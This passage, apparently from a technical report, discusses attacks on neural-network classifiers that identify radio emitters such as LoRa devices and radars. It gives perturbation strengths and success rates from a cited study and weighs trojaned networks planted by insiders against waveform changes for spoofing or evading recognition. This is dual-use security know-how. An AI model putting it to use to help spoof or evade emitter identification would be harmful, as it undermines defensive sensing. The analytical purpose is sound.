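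An attacker needs a substitute network to compute adversarial perturbations, and must tailor the more exact kinds to each signal. In tests by Ma and colleagues with full knowledge of the victim's network, perturbations 30 dB weaker than the signal made the classifier attribute 21.3% of packets to a chosen LoRa device. This rose to 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB. A reusable perturbation, which only had to cause some wrong label, worked about as well four months later. However, the researchers added the perturbations to the processed spectrogram that the classifier reads. A transmitter would have to produce a radio signal that still gave the same altered spectrogram after reception.

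The advantage of a trojan over these methods is that an insider can train the network to respond to a feature the emitter can easily send, and can choose the resulting label. This is worth the effort mainly when the attacker needs a particular false identity on demand and cannot produce a convincing copy of the real signal. If a state has no inside access and its radar only has to avoid recognition for a few hours, changing the waveform is a better option.
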